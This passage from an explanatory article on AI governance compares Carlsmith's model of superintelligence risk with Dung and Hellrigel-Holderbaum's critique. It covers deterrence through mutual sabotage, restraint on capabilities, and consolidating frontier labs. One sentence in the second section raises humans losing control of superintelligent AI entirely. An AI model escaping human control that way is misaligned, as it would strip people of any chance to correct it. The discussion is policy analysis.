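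Another proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", would enforce restraint through the threat of attack, with each state sabotaging any rival that rushed towards superintelligence. Carlsmith lists such a regime as one possible waystation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it deserves study but see serious weaknesses. A state could bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden training run was under way there. The regime would also be temporary, since better algorithms and chips would eventually make large, visible data centres unnecessary. The regime would keep the frontier within the safety range by accepting a higher risk of war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether that risk is greater than in an open race.

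### One risk at a time

Carlsmith can reasonably reply that a model of one risk need not cover all of them. The five dangers also rest on substantially different assumptions, so a single diagram for all of them would probably describe each one badly. If people lost control of superintelligent AI completely, they would have no chance to deal with the other dangers. He also says openly that his planning can end once people have safe access to the benefits of a minimal form of superintelligence.

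People use the model to make plans, but some of the dangers continue after that point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that each risk can return at later stages of AI development. A country could get through the arrival of superintelligence safely and still have its government overthrown with the same technology ten years later. A race makes it harder to build the laws and institutions that could prevent this, because competitors keep secret what legislators and the public would need to know. Someone worried about all five dangers therefore has a stronger reason for capability restraint than someone who worries only about loss of control.

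But the form of restraint matters too. For example, a government could merge all its country's frontier companies into one closely guarded project. This would reduce the number of careless developers and end the domestic race, so the plan would look very good on Carlsmith's diagram. It would also put the strongest AI systems under a single owner and could convince rival countries that they had to attack before the project succeeded.
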